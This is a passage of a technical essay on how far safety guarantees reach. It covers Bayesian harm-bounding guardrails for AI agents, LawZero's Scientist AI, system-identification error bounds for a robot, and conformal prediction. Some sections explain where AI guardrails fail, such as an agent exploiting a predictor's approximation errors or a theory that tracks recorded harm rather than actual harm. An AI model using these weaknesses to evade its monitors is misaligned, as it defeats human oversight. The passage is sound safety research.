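then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every step and for every action the agent might consider.

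The condition on α keeps the true theory in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior stays at or above δ times its prior, which is more than α. Since the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most one, the true theory then always passes the test. With a larger α, an unlucky run of data could push the true theory below the cut-off, and the maximum would then cover only false theories. On the new floor, the slippery theory has a prior of 10%, so for δ = 0.01 the engineer needs an α below 0.001. The guardrail then still reports 20% after sixty clean steps.

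Since δ covers the whole run, this risk does not build up with each step, unlike the error rate ε in the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues. The probability of harm still grows with each step. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a true harm probability of 10%, has about a 93% chance of causing harm, even if its guardrail estimates each probability exactly.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that does not require the ranking. This bound is the largest product, across theories, of a theory's posterior and the probability of harm under it, divided by δ times the prior probability of the true theory. When that prior is small, the bound is often above 1 and so doesn't limit the probability of harm.

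### The prior weight of the truth

The usefulness of Proposition 4.5 depends on the prior of the true theory. Suppose there are 1,024 theories with equal priors and the engineer accepts a 5% risk that the bound fails. Then α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If the true theory instead has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the engineer accepts a 1% risk, α must be below about 10⁻³², and as many as 10³² theories could each have enough weight to stay in the set. Until much more evidence arrives, the guardrail rules out very few theories, and some of those that remain probably predict harm from almost any action.

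A prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is not extreme. The weights must sum to one, so infinitely many theories cannot all have the same weight. A common choice halves the weight for each extra bit needed to write a theory down, which gives a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to a theory 100 bits long, or about a dozen characters of text.

Evidence can remove theories even at such a low cut-off, provided that they make different predictions about what the agent observes. Suppose a rival starts with the same weight as the leading theory, and each observation favours the leader two to one. The guardrail drops the rival after about 15 observations if α is 0.00005, and after about 107 if α is 10⁻³². But a rival loses no weight if it disagrees with the leader only about conditions that nobody has tried. This is the case for many dangerous actions, because a careful engineer avoids trying them.

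Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the data could favour the wrong theory. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. While the records are accurate, the ratio of the two theories' posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If a record is false, the theory about records becomes more probable relative to the theory about harm. A very small α protects against this by keeping both theories in the set.

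Someone therefore has to supply a lower limit on the prior of a theory that nobody has identified. This is easy with 1,024 equally weighted theories, because whoever drew up the list has guaranteed that the true theory is on it. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes the training target as the posterior, "assuming somebody gives us a fairly uninformed flat prior". Taking the prior from a language model would make the limit harder to check. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) approximates a posterior over hypotheses written in ordinary language. It samples hypotheses from the model but never computes their priors, because doing so is intractable. An engineer using this method could not get the true theory's prior from it, even after someone had identified that theory.

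### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small gambling problem. An agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm has ten features, which the agent can see and which are either on or off. An arm's average reward is the number of its active features that appear on a hidden list, and each reward varies randomly around that average. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight.

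If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent therefore seeks the same high rewards that cause harm, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Before each choice, a guardrail estimates the probability that each arm will cause an explosion and forbids any arm whose estimate exceeds a limit C. If it forbids all ten arms, the episode also ends. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

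| Guardrail | Harm estimate it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory's probability | Almost no explosions when C is small, but many when C is 0.1 |
| Posterior average | The average over all theories | No explosions when C is small; frequent ones and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail when C is larger |
| Independent-data bound | The theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious, although its assumptions do not hold here |
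| Proposition 4.5 | The highest probability in the plausible set | Depends strongly on α |

With α near zero, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this problem, the theorem offers protection only when α is below about 0.001, even if one accepts almost any δ, and at such values the agent did very little.

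A second test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. The agent chose arms at random, and nothing stopped the episode. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees. But among actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low, and the good overall record came from less dangerous actions. A developer who tuned α until the bound held 95% of the time could therefore end up with a guardrail that usually fails on the dangerous actions it is meant to stop.

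The experiment also favoured the method because the true theory was always among the 1,024 theories and the computer could calculate every posterior exactly.

### When no theory in the set is true

Both harm bounds assume that the true theory is in the set and has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a coin example to show that the posterior can otherwise fail to converge. The coin is fair, but the set contains only two theories, which give heads a probability of, say, 60% and 40%. Each head multiplies the odds for the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

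After 400 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails have about a one-in-three chance of differing by at least 20, which gives one of the theories odds of more than 3,000 to one. Suppose the favored theory is the one that gives heads a 60% chance, and tails on the next toss would be harmful. A guardrail with an α of 0.01 drops the other theory and reports a 40% chance of harm when the true chance is 50%, and more data does not correct this error.

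For independent data, the 2024 paper remarks that if the true theory is missing, the posterior should concentrate on the theories that predict the observations best on average. But the theory that predicts best on average may predict harm badly. Suppose a robot suffers a serious fault on one step in 1,000. Theory A describes the ordinary noise in its movements exactly but puts the fault rate at one in 10,000. Theory B has the correct fault rate, but its average for the noise is off by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. At ten steps a second, an hour of data typically favours A by about 10⁵⁶ to one. Even an α of 10⁻³² would then usually remove B, and the guardrail would understate the risk of a fault tenfold.

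The posterior may also fail to find the closest theory. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) demonstrated this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, where "misspecified" means that the set of theories does not include the truth. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. On tails, they recorded the point (0, 0). The theories were curves of increasing complexity, and each assumed the same amount of noise at every x. That was false because the points at the origin had no noise.

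The set of theories included the flat line y = 0, which had a substantial prior and was the closest theory to the truth. But as the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves, which predicted y badly. The points at the origin caused the problem, even though they looked easy because they lay exactly on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen left them out, ordinary Bayesian inference did well.

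Their explanation is that a Bayesian forecast mixes many theories, and a mixture can behave unlike any theory in it. Curves that agree near the origin and diverge elsewhere can together imitate uneven noise, even though no single theory in the set allows it. The mixture then assigns high probability to the data although the individual curves fit it poorly. This matters for Proposition 4.5 because its guardrail uses the theories one at a time.

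Grünwald and van Ommen's repair weakens the data's influence by raising each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.4, about the value their method chose for one data set of 100 points, evidence of 1,000 to one counts as 16 to one. The repair greatly improved predictions when the theories were wrong, with little loss when they were right. However, the best η depends on the unknown truth, and the repair targets average prediction error, which does not bound the probability of a particular harm. They caution that whether such failures arise in real data needs further study. In a related test with one large but finite model, Bayesian inference eventually recovered, but only with vastly more data than a correct model would need.

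A wrong prior can also mislead when the set of theories includes the true one. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that with a wrong prior, there are always some false hypotheses that the posterior frequently supports strongly.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero is trying to use these ideas to build Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the proposal, which uses a posterior that favours simple theories consistent with the data. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would begin as guardrails for other developers' systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

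Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They deal with missing theories by using an enormous set of causal models, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length, and giving every model some prior weight. They assume that at least one model in the set is correct, since every known scientific model can be expressed in this way. Making the set so large makes it more plausible that it contains a correct model, but leaves that model with a smaller share of the prior. Under the rule that halves the weight for each bit, a correct model that took a megabyte of code would have a weight of roughly 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and Proposition 4.5 would be useless.

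The 2026 guardrail works without that proposition. It estimates how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a limit. The estimate approximates the average over theories (6.9% for the committee) rather than the highest plausible figure (60%). An average needs no α, but it gives no guarantee about the true theory. The paper instead defines safety relative to the posterior. Whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

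The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. The theorem groups predictors by training error and takes the share of each group that is dangerous before training begins. The largest share, multiplied by the most that training could increase it, bounds the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor. Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. The paper argues that the share is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a predictor has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

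The theorem does not assume independence, and it counts only departures from the posterior. If the training data contained little about how isolation affects vulnerable people, the posterior could be wrong about all 10,000 messages in the same direction, and the predictor would reproduce that mistake. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the case does not cover honest mistakes and rests on assumptions.

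Two open problems from the 2024 paper also remain. One is approximation error, since a neural network will only estimate the posterior, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. With an α of 0.00005, an error of one part in 10,000 would be enough to drop the true theory. The 2026 paper proposes safety margins, so that a limit of 5% becomes 4% if the predictor is always within one percentage point of the posterior. It leaves the size of that error to future work.

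The other problem is that a complete theory of the world is too large to handle. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues hoped for bounds that use only partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong. The 2026 design adds a component that proposes a few relevant unknowns for each question, and the predictor averages over them. For the tank, one unknown is whether the operator left the relief valve on. If the pump has a 4% chance of failing, the chance of overheating is 0.4% with the valve on and 4% with it off. If both valve states are equally likely, the average is 2.2%. A predictor that gives 1% when asked directly is inconsistent, and LawZero's training would penalise the mismatch.

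*Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models, which have no such training, already pass this kind of test when they must infer the unknown from evidence. Earlier studies it cites found that models break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one. A wrong model can still pass the test, as it can the consistency checks Ammann proposes for scientific models. For example, a predictor that treated pump failure as impossible would answer zero by both routes.

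## Bounds from system identification

Control engineers usually start from one equation with unknown numbers in it, rather than from a large set of theories. In a process called system identification, they run the machine, record its inputs and outputs, and use the record to estimate the numbers and the likely error in them. Goodwin, Gevers and Ninness (1992) wrote in *Quantifying the Error in Estimated Transfer Functions* that identification theory could not yet provide the error bounds that designers of robust controllers required. The theory has since improved a great deal, but each of its guarantees still depends on assumptions about the noise or the form of the equation.

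### Least squares in the corridor

Suppose the engineer no longer trusts the corridor robot's coefficient of 0.8 and wants to estimate it from a log of positions. For any candidate value a, the model predicts that the next position will be a times the present one. Least squares picks the a that makes the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. For this robot, the estimate is:

â = Σ x(k) x(k+1) / Σ x(k)²

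The estimate is slightly off because of the random pushes w(k). Csáji, Campi and Weyer (2018), in *Sign-Perturbed Sums*, set out the standard way to calculate a confidence region around it. The engineer first estimates the variance of the pushes, σ², from the prediction errors that remain after the fit. The region then contains every coefficient within a certain distance of â. For a single coefficient and 95% confidence, the distance is:

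1.96 × σ / √(Σ x(k)²)

The pushes add noise to the measurement, but they also move the robot more, which makes it easier to measure. At each step the position keeps 0.8², or 64%, of its variance and gains σ², so its variance settles at σ²/0.36. With N samples, the sum under the root is about Nσ²/0.36, so the σ cancels and the distance is about 1.18/√N, whatever the size of the pushes.

If the estimate is exactly 0.8, a log of 400 samples puts the upper end of the region at 0.859. The robot could then drift up to 0.1/(1 − 0.859) = 0.71 m from the centre line, which is beyond the wall, so the certificate fails. With 10,000 samples, the upper end is 0.812 and the position limit is 0.53 m, so the certificate holds. At ten steps a second, the first log takes 40 seconds to record and the second about 17 minutes. About 1,250 samples would put the upper end at the critical value of 0.833, but half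 of such logs would give an estimate above 0.8, and the certificate would fail.

The longer log provides evidence only for the coefficient. The engineer still supplies the 0.1 m limit on the pushes, because least squares estimates their typical size, not their maximum size.

The calculation also assumes that the pushes are independent. Suppose an uneven floor makes each push tend to reverse half of the one before. As the log grows, the estimate then converges to 0.5 instead of 0.8. With pushes of up to 0.1 m, the engineer would certify a position limit of 0.2 m, although the true worst case is still 0.5 m.

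### Guarantees for a finite log

Even with independent pushes, the 95% is only approximate, because it comes from the central limit theorem, whose approximation becomes exact as the number of samples goes to infinity. Csáji and colleagues write that with finite data such a region "should only be used as a heuristic". Researchers have therefore looked for bounds they can prove for a log of a given length.

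*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) uses such a bound to design a controller. The linear quadratic regulator is the standard problem of steering a linear system at the lowest average cost, where the cost grows with the square of the error and of the control effort. An engineer fits the system's coefficients by least squares, bounds the distance between the fitted and true coefficients with a chosen probability, and then designs a controller for the worst system within that distance. The controller's cost exceeds the best possible cost by a fraction that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the paper's simulations, controllers designed for the fitted model alone were often unstable, even with plenty of data.

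The proof requires independent samples, and successive positions in one log are not independent. Dean and colleagues therefore restart the system for every run and use only the last step of each. For a single coefficient, one of their bounds replaces the 1.96 with 2 + √(2 ln(1/δ)), where δ is the accepted risk. At a risk of 5%, this multiplier is 4.45. The corridor certificate would then require about 6,400 separate runs, compared with about 1,250 samples under the approximate formula.

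They also describe a less demanding method, the bootstrap, which simulates the fitted model many times, refits it to each simulation and measures the spread of the results. For mission-critical systems, they recommend the proven bounds. Because the bootstrap simulates from the fitted model, it cannot show that the model has the wrong form.

Their noise assumption contradicts the corridor certificate's when both are applied to the same pushes. They assume Gaussian noise, which has no maximum, whereas the certificate assumes that no push exceeds 0.1 m. If the pushes were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 cm, one would exceed 0.1 m about every two days.

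*Global Non-Asymptotic Confidence Sets for General Linear Models* (Campi and Weyer, 2005) requires much less information about the noise. The noise must be independent from step to step and symmetric about zero, but its size and distribution can be unknown. If a candidate model is the true one, its prediction errors are pure noise, so the product of two successive errors is as likely to be positive as negative. If the candidate is wrong, the products tend towards one sign. The method adds up these products over many different subsets of the log and rejects a candidate if nearly all the sums have the same sign. The paper shows how to calculate the exact probability that this rule rejects the true model, for a log of any length.

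Campi and Weyer's example shows how badly the usual region can fail. They simulated a system under feedback control with a test signal whose variance was a millionth of the noise variance, and recorded about 2,050 samples. The standard 90% region was small and lay around a false model. In the true system, a positive command raised the output, with a coefficient of 0.3. In the false model, the coefficient was −0.9, so the same command lowered the output. A controller designed for every model in that region would have been designed for systems that respond in the wrong direction. Their own 90% set had two separate pieces, one around the false model and one around the true one. The data were not enough to tell the two models apart, and a controller that had to be safe for both would have had to allow for a response in either direction.

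Such failures are not typical. Carè, Csáji and colleagues report in *Finite-Sample System Identification* that the guaranteed regions are often about as large as the approximate ones, so an engineer who uses a method with a proof often loses little except computing time.

### Set membership and its noise limit

A worst-case certificate needs a region that is certain to contain the true coefficient, so a 95% confidence region is not enough. Set-membership estimation assumes a hard limit on the noise and keeps every coefficient that could have produced the data within that limit. Suppose the robot is 0.3 m from the centre line and then 0.16 m from it. If no push moves it more than 0.1 m, then 0.3 × a must lie between 0.06 and 0.26, so a lies between 0.2 and 0.867. Each further observation gives another range, and the engineer keeps the values that lie in all of them.

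| Position | Next position | Coefficients allowed if pushes stay within 0.1 m | Coefficients allowed if pushes stay within 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.16 m | 0.200 to 0.867 | 0.367 to 0.700 |
| 0.40 m | 0.23 m | 0.325 to 0.825 | 0.450 to 0.700 |
| 0.20 m | 0.21 m | 0.550 to 1.550 | 0.800 to 1.300 |
| All three | | 0.550 to 0.825 | None |

With the correct limit of 0.1 m, the first two observations alone reduce the upper end to 0.825. This gives a position limit of 0.57 m, which is low enough for the certificate to hold. Least squares needed more than a thousand samples because it did not use the hard limit. These two observations are unusually informative because the robot was far from the centre line and the pushes were close to their maximum.

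The last column shows what happens if the engineer assumes a limit of 0.05 m when the true limit is 0.1 m. After two observations, the set runs from 0.45 to 0.70. It looks better than the correct set because it is narrower, but it excludes the true value of 0.8. The engineer would calculate a position limit of 0.05/(1 − 0.70), or about 0.17 m, which is a third of the true limit. The third observation leaves the set empty, which shows that some assumption is false. This is a simple case of model invalidation. But a wrong set may become empty only late, and until it does, the engineer gets no warning.

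*Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the first proven rates at which such sets shrink for dynamical systems. If the noise comes close to its limit often enough, as uniform noise does, the set's width falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of samples. A hundred times more data therefore makes the set a hundred times narrower, but a least-squares region only ten times narrower. In simulations based on the flight dynamics of a Boeing 747, the sets were smaller than 90% least-squares regions. If the assumed noise limit is too large, the set still contains the true parameters, but it stops shrinking at a width proportional to the excess.

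The set is guaranteed to contain the true coefficient as long as the noise stays within its limit, but it is guaranteed to shrink only if the noise is also random. If a draught always pushed the robot outwards by 4% of its offset, the log would be the same as that of a robot with a coefficient of 0.84, and no amount of data could distinguish the two cases.

The whole method therefore depends on a number that the engineer had before collecting any data. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) follows the usual practice of having the user choose a noise limit that holds for every sample. Li and colleagues defend hard limits by arguing that wind disturbances on aircraft are bounded in practice. A physical maximum for wind presumably exists, but aircraft sometimes encounter gusts stronger than the figures regulators specify.

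Li and colleagues also estimate the limit from the data. They find the coefficient that minimizes the largest prediction error and take that error as a first estimate. For the three observations in the table, the coefficient is 0.733 and the error is 0.063 m. This is below the true limit of 0.1 m, and even below the largest push in the log, 0.09 m. The estimate can never be too high, because the fit absorbs some of the noise. Used directly, it would give a position limit of 0.24 m, less than half the true one. They therefore add a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and prove that the resulting set contains the true coefficient with high probability. The size of that margin depends on how often the noise comes close to its maximum, so the engineer has to assume that frequency instead of the largest push.

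*Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos et al., 2026) allows noise without a maximum, provided that the engineer knows its variance. If the true variance is smaller than assumed, the set may never shrink to a single model, and if it is larger, the set eventually becomes empty. The method also covers nonlinear systems whose unknown coefficients enter the equation linearly. The proven rate of shrinking is slow, since halving the set's radius can take 16 times as much data.

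The main finite-sample results make the following assumptions.

| Result | Noise | System | Order of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Independent and Gaussian | Linear, with every state measured and independent restarts | Same as the true system |
| Campi and Weyer | Independent and symmetric about zero, of unknown size | Linear and stable under control | Same as the true system |
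| Li and colleagues | Within a known limit; to make the set shrink, also independent and often near the limit | Linear, with every state measured | Same as the true system |

The order of a model is roughly how much of the past it needs to predict the next step. The corridor equation has order one because it uses only the present position. If the steering responds with a delay, the true order is higher, and none of these guarantees applies to the simple equation.

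### Errors that more data cannot remove

Goodwin and colleagues split the error of an estimated model into variance error and bias error. The variance error comes from the noise in the particular log, so it would differ in another log. Its variance typically falls in proportion to 1/N. The bias error is the gap between the real system and the best model that the chosen equation allows, and it remains even with unlimited data.

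In the first corridor example, the controller steers with a delay, removing a fifth of the offset from three steps earlier. If an engineer fits the simple equation to this robot, the estimate converges to 0.888, which does not describe any part of the machine. After a million samples, the usual formula would give a margin of about ±0.001, but no coefficient in that range matches the robot's behaviour. After a single push of 0.1 m, the real robot eventually overshoots the centre line by about 2 cm, while the fitted model predicts that it returns without crossing. Unmodelled dynamics of this kind can also make a controller unstable.

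An engineer could treat the missing behaviour as part of the disturbance. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, describes set-membership methods in which one disturbance term covers noise, nonlinear dynamics and measurement errors, all within a "known bound". This approach is valid only if the bound covers the missing behaviour, which is hard to ensure for an effect like the steering delay.

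Goodwin and colleagues proposed a statistical estimate of the response that the model leaves out. They treat this missing response as a random draw from a family of responses that fade over time, and they use the data to estimate how large it typically is and how fast it fades. The engineer still has to choose the family but no longer has to supply these numbers. In simulations, the resulting confidence regions were realistic. However, the analysis excludes data recorded under feedback, and the corridor robot operates under feedback.

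They also argued that hard limits are the wrong aim. A hard limit has to include rare outliers and treat them as if they could occur at every step, which makes the bounds very wide. Since prior assumptions are never certain, they wrote, control designers should accept confidence regions instead of absolute bounds. Confidence regions are reasonable for a factory process in which an occasional excursion reduces output. They suit a worst-case certificate less well, because the certificate would have to be probabilistic.

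Another of their results is that, with limited, noisy data, the model with the smallest total error is usually simpler than the true system, because every extra coefficient adds variance. An engineer who wants good predictions may therefore deliberately leave out real dynamics, and a proof based on that model still has to account for them.

A later method, presented in *Non-asymptotic confidence regions for model parameters in the presence of unmodelled dynamics* (Campi, Ko and Weyer, 2009), gives exact guarantees even when the model omits something, provided the engineer chooses the input at random. In the paper's example, the output is 1.0 times the present input plus 0.1 times the previous one, plus noise with an average of 0.5. The model contains only the first coefficient. The engineer sets each of 25 inputs to +1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin. Because the tosses are independent of everything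 else, the omitted effects are equally likely to have the same sign as the present input or the opposite sign, so they cannot systematically bias the result. The method gave an interval from 0.80 to 1.12 for the first coefficient, with an exact 80% chance of containing the true value.

That interval does not account for the omitted 0.1. A certificate for the whole system also needs a bound on that term, which the engineer would have to get from a larger model or prior knowledge. The method also needs an input, or a related signal, that is random and independent of the noise. A robot in normal service steers in response to its own position, so the engineer would have to add a random test signal.

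### Exciting the system without harming anyone

A log only covers behaviour that occurred while it was recorded. Suppose the corridor robot's steering can correct by at most 0.04 m in one step. The simple equation, in which the robot corrects a fifth of its offset at each step, then holds only within 0.2 m of the centre line. On calm days no push exceeds 0.04 m, and the robot stays within that range. A log of 10,000 samples from calm days therefore supports a coefficient of 0.8 and a position limit of 0.53 m for pushes of up to 0.1 m. But on a windy day, a steady push of 0.1 m takes the robot into the wall in nine steps, because the correction stays at 0.04 m once the offset exceeds 0.2 m.

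Engineers require the input to be persistently exciting, meaning that it keeps moving the system in every direction that the model describes. In Dean and colleagues' bound, the error depends on the direction in which noise and inputs move the system least, so the error is larger when the input falls short of this requirement. The requirement applies only to directions in the model, however. The calm log meets it for the simple equation but contains no information about the steering limit.

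If the model is wrong, the choice of input also affects which wrong model the learner picks. *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set* (Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli, 2026) studies a learner that must choose from a short list of models, none of them true. The best choice is the model with the smallest error, weighted by how much each part of the system varied during the experiment. Suppose a robot keeps 0.80 of its offset at each step and moves 0.20 m for each unit of steering command. One candidate model has 0.80 and 0.10, and another has 0.75 and 0.20. If the commands have less than a quarter of the variance of the positions, the first candidate is the best choice, although it halves the effect of steering. The paper proves that the chance of missing the best choice falls exponentially with more data. With weak steering commands, more data would therefore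 make the learner almost certain to pick the model that is wrong about steering.

Testing the system harder to remedy this can cause the accident that the certificate is meant to prevent. If natural pushes reach 0.1 m, a test signal in the corridor has to stay below 0.02 m to keep the robot off the wall. This calculation assumes that the coefficient is 0.8, which the experiment is supposed to establish. On a calm day, the same signal could take the robot past 0.2 m and reveal the steering limit. But a push of 0.04 m and a test signal of 0.02 m in the same direction together exceed the 0.04 m correction, so the robot could also hit the wall.

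Li and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which a controller keeps the system within its limits for every model in an initial uncertainty set, and the engineer adds a small random signal within the remaining margin. As data arrive, the set shrinks and the controller can use more of the available space. The initial set has to contain the true system before the first experiment, so it must come from physics, expert judgement or earlier tests. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) shows that suitable prior knowledge allows inputs that outperform persistently exciting ones. It does not cover experiments in which the system's path must stay within safety limits, and leaves those to future work.

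### Nonlinear and learned models

*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies nonlinear systems whose equation is a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights, such as a pendulum of unknown mass and length or a drone of unknown mass and inertia. It proves that random inputs are enough to identify such a system if the functions are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes each of them near every point. The least-squares error then falls in proportion to 1/√T, as it does for linear systems.

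Real-analytic functions help because they cannot be exactly zero in one region and non-zero in another. An effect that is strong near the wall must therefore also be present, however weakly, near the centre line. The steering limit is not analytic, since its effect is exactly zero within 0.2 m of the centre line. Musavi and colleagues give counterexamples in which random inputs can fail even for smooth functions, if those functions are not analytic.

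The result also assumes bounded noise, a stable system and a correct list of functions. Musavi and colleagues extend it to neural networks with a common smooth activation function if only the last layer is adjusted. The theorem then covers that layer's weights, but it does not bound the error that remains if the fixed layers cannot represent the real dynamics.

Gaussian process regression fits a flexible curve to the data without needing a fixed list of functions, and surrounds the curve with an error band that widens where data are scarce. Safe-exploration algorithms test an input only if the whole band at that input is within the safety limit. For a worst-case guarantee, the width of the band depends on the value the engineer sets for the function's norm, which is larger for functions that are bigger or vary more sharply. If that value is too low, the true function can leave the band, and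 an input that looks safe may be dangerous.

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes a known bound on the norm of the unknown function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls this assumption "a severe limitation", because its authors know of no way to derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. It concludes that algorithms relying on the bound cannot currently ensure safety in practice. An engineer can look up a heater's rating or measure a gust, but has no comparable source for the norm of an unknown function.

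Some recent work makes better use of the bound once it has been supplied. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, derive the tightest possible band for functions with several outputs and illustrate it with an example inspired by quadrotor flight. Tighter bands have practical value. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared several bands in the same simulated control task, and a widely used older one had the lowest success rate.

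*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data. Its algorithm generates random functions, calculates their norms and uses them to find a value that the true norm is unlikely to exceed. The proof assumes that the norms of the real function and the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. An engineer has only one real function, so a single experiment cannot test this assumption.

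## Bounds from conformal prediction and random sampling

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, uses a model's errors on a set of calibration cases to set a margin around its next prediction. The method limits how often the true value falls outside that margin, and it works with any model, however inaccurate. It does not need the noise limits or the correct equation on which system identification usually relies, but it does assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration and future cases carries no information.

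### The rank argument

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. The engineer splits the data, fits the model on one part and measures its errors on the other, the calibration set. The procedure below is for the corridor robot and assumes for now that the robot's steps are exchangeable.

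1. Take the equation that predicts the next position as 0.8 times the present one.
2. On 999 steps that played no part in fitting it, record the distance between the predicted and the actual next position.
3. Choose a miss rate α, here 1%, and sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 999 + 1 by 1 − α, which gives 990, and take the 990th smallest error as the radius. (If the product is not a whole number, round it up.)
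5. Predict that the next position will lie within this radius of the equation's answer.

The proof only requires counting. The 999 recorded errors and the next, unseen error make 1,000. If they are exchangeable and no two are equal, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. If its rank is 990 or lower, at most 989 of the recorded errors are smaller, so it cannot exceed the 990th smallest of them. The chance of this is 990 in 1,000, or 99%. By the same argument, with n calibration errors, the coverage (how often the true outcome falls inside the predicted set) is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

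The proof does not require the equation to be correct. If the robot's steering has a delay that the equation omits, the recorded errors include the effect of the delay, and the radius grows to match. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that prediction sets from a bad model still have valid coverage but may be too large to be useful.

### What a 1% miss rate allows

Suppose the radius comes out at 0.1 m. The engineer should expect about ten errors larger than that in every 1,000 steps, or one every ten seconds on average at ten steps a second. The radius is therefore not a worst-case bound, although it looks like the one in the original corridor certificate. The method also doesn't limit how large these errors can be, so the robot could be 0.11 m or a whole metre from its predicted position.

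A smaller miss rate α requires more data. The engineer needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration errors to get a finite radius, and with exactly that number the radius is the largest error in the log.

| Miss rate per step | Fewest calibration errors | Length of log at ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 17 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 28 hours |
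| 2.8 in 10 million (enough for a 99% guarantee over an hour) | about 3.6 million | about 100 hours |

The 99% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A particular log fixes the radius, which then has its own true miss rate. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for control engineers, gives the distribution of this rate. For 999 errors and a 1% target, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine logs in ten, and it exceeds 1% for about 46% of logs. The engineer cannot tell from the log whether its rate exceeds 1%. Setting the radius to the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th reduces the chance of a true miss rate above 1% to about 3%.

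### Rare situations

Coverage is an average over situations too. Suppose a side door is open on 1% of steps, and the draught from it always pushes the robot beyond the radius. If the bound never fails while the door is shut, coverage is still exactly 99%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of all patients and wrong for every patient under 25.

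A patient would prefer conditional coverage, meaning that the 95% holds for people with exactly the same age, symptoms and history. Statisticians have proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. A method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must give prediction intervals of infinite expected length wherever the inputs vary continuously. This is because a finite log almost never contains a case with exactly the patient's inputs, and unless outcomes are assumed to vary smoothly, the patient's outcome could differ completely from those of similar patients.

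Barber and colleagues therefore examined a weaker goal, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve it is to reduce the overall miss rate to 0.5%, so that even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of it. The paper's main theorem shows that no method can achieve the goal with intervals that are essentially narrower on average. For the robot, 99% coverage in every situation that makes up at least 1% of steps would require an overall miss rate of 1 in 10,000, so the radius would have to cover almost everything in the log.

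Stronger guarantees are possible if the engineer names the groups in advance. Steps with the door open can have their own calibration set and radius. A 1% miss rate needs 99 such steps, which would take about 9,900 steps of driving to collect. Barber and colleagues also prove that a similar method can give intervals close to the best of their kind for a large family of overlapping groups, if the family is simple enough for the amount of data. But the engineer has to know that the door matters and record whether it is open.

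### Scoring whole runs

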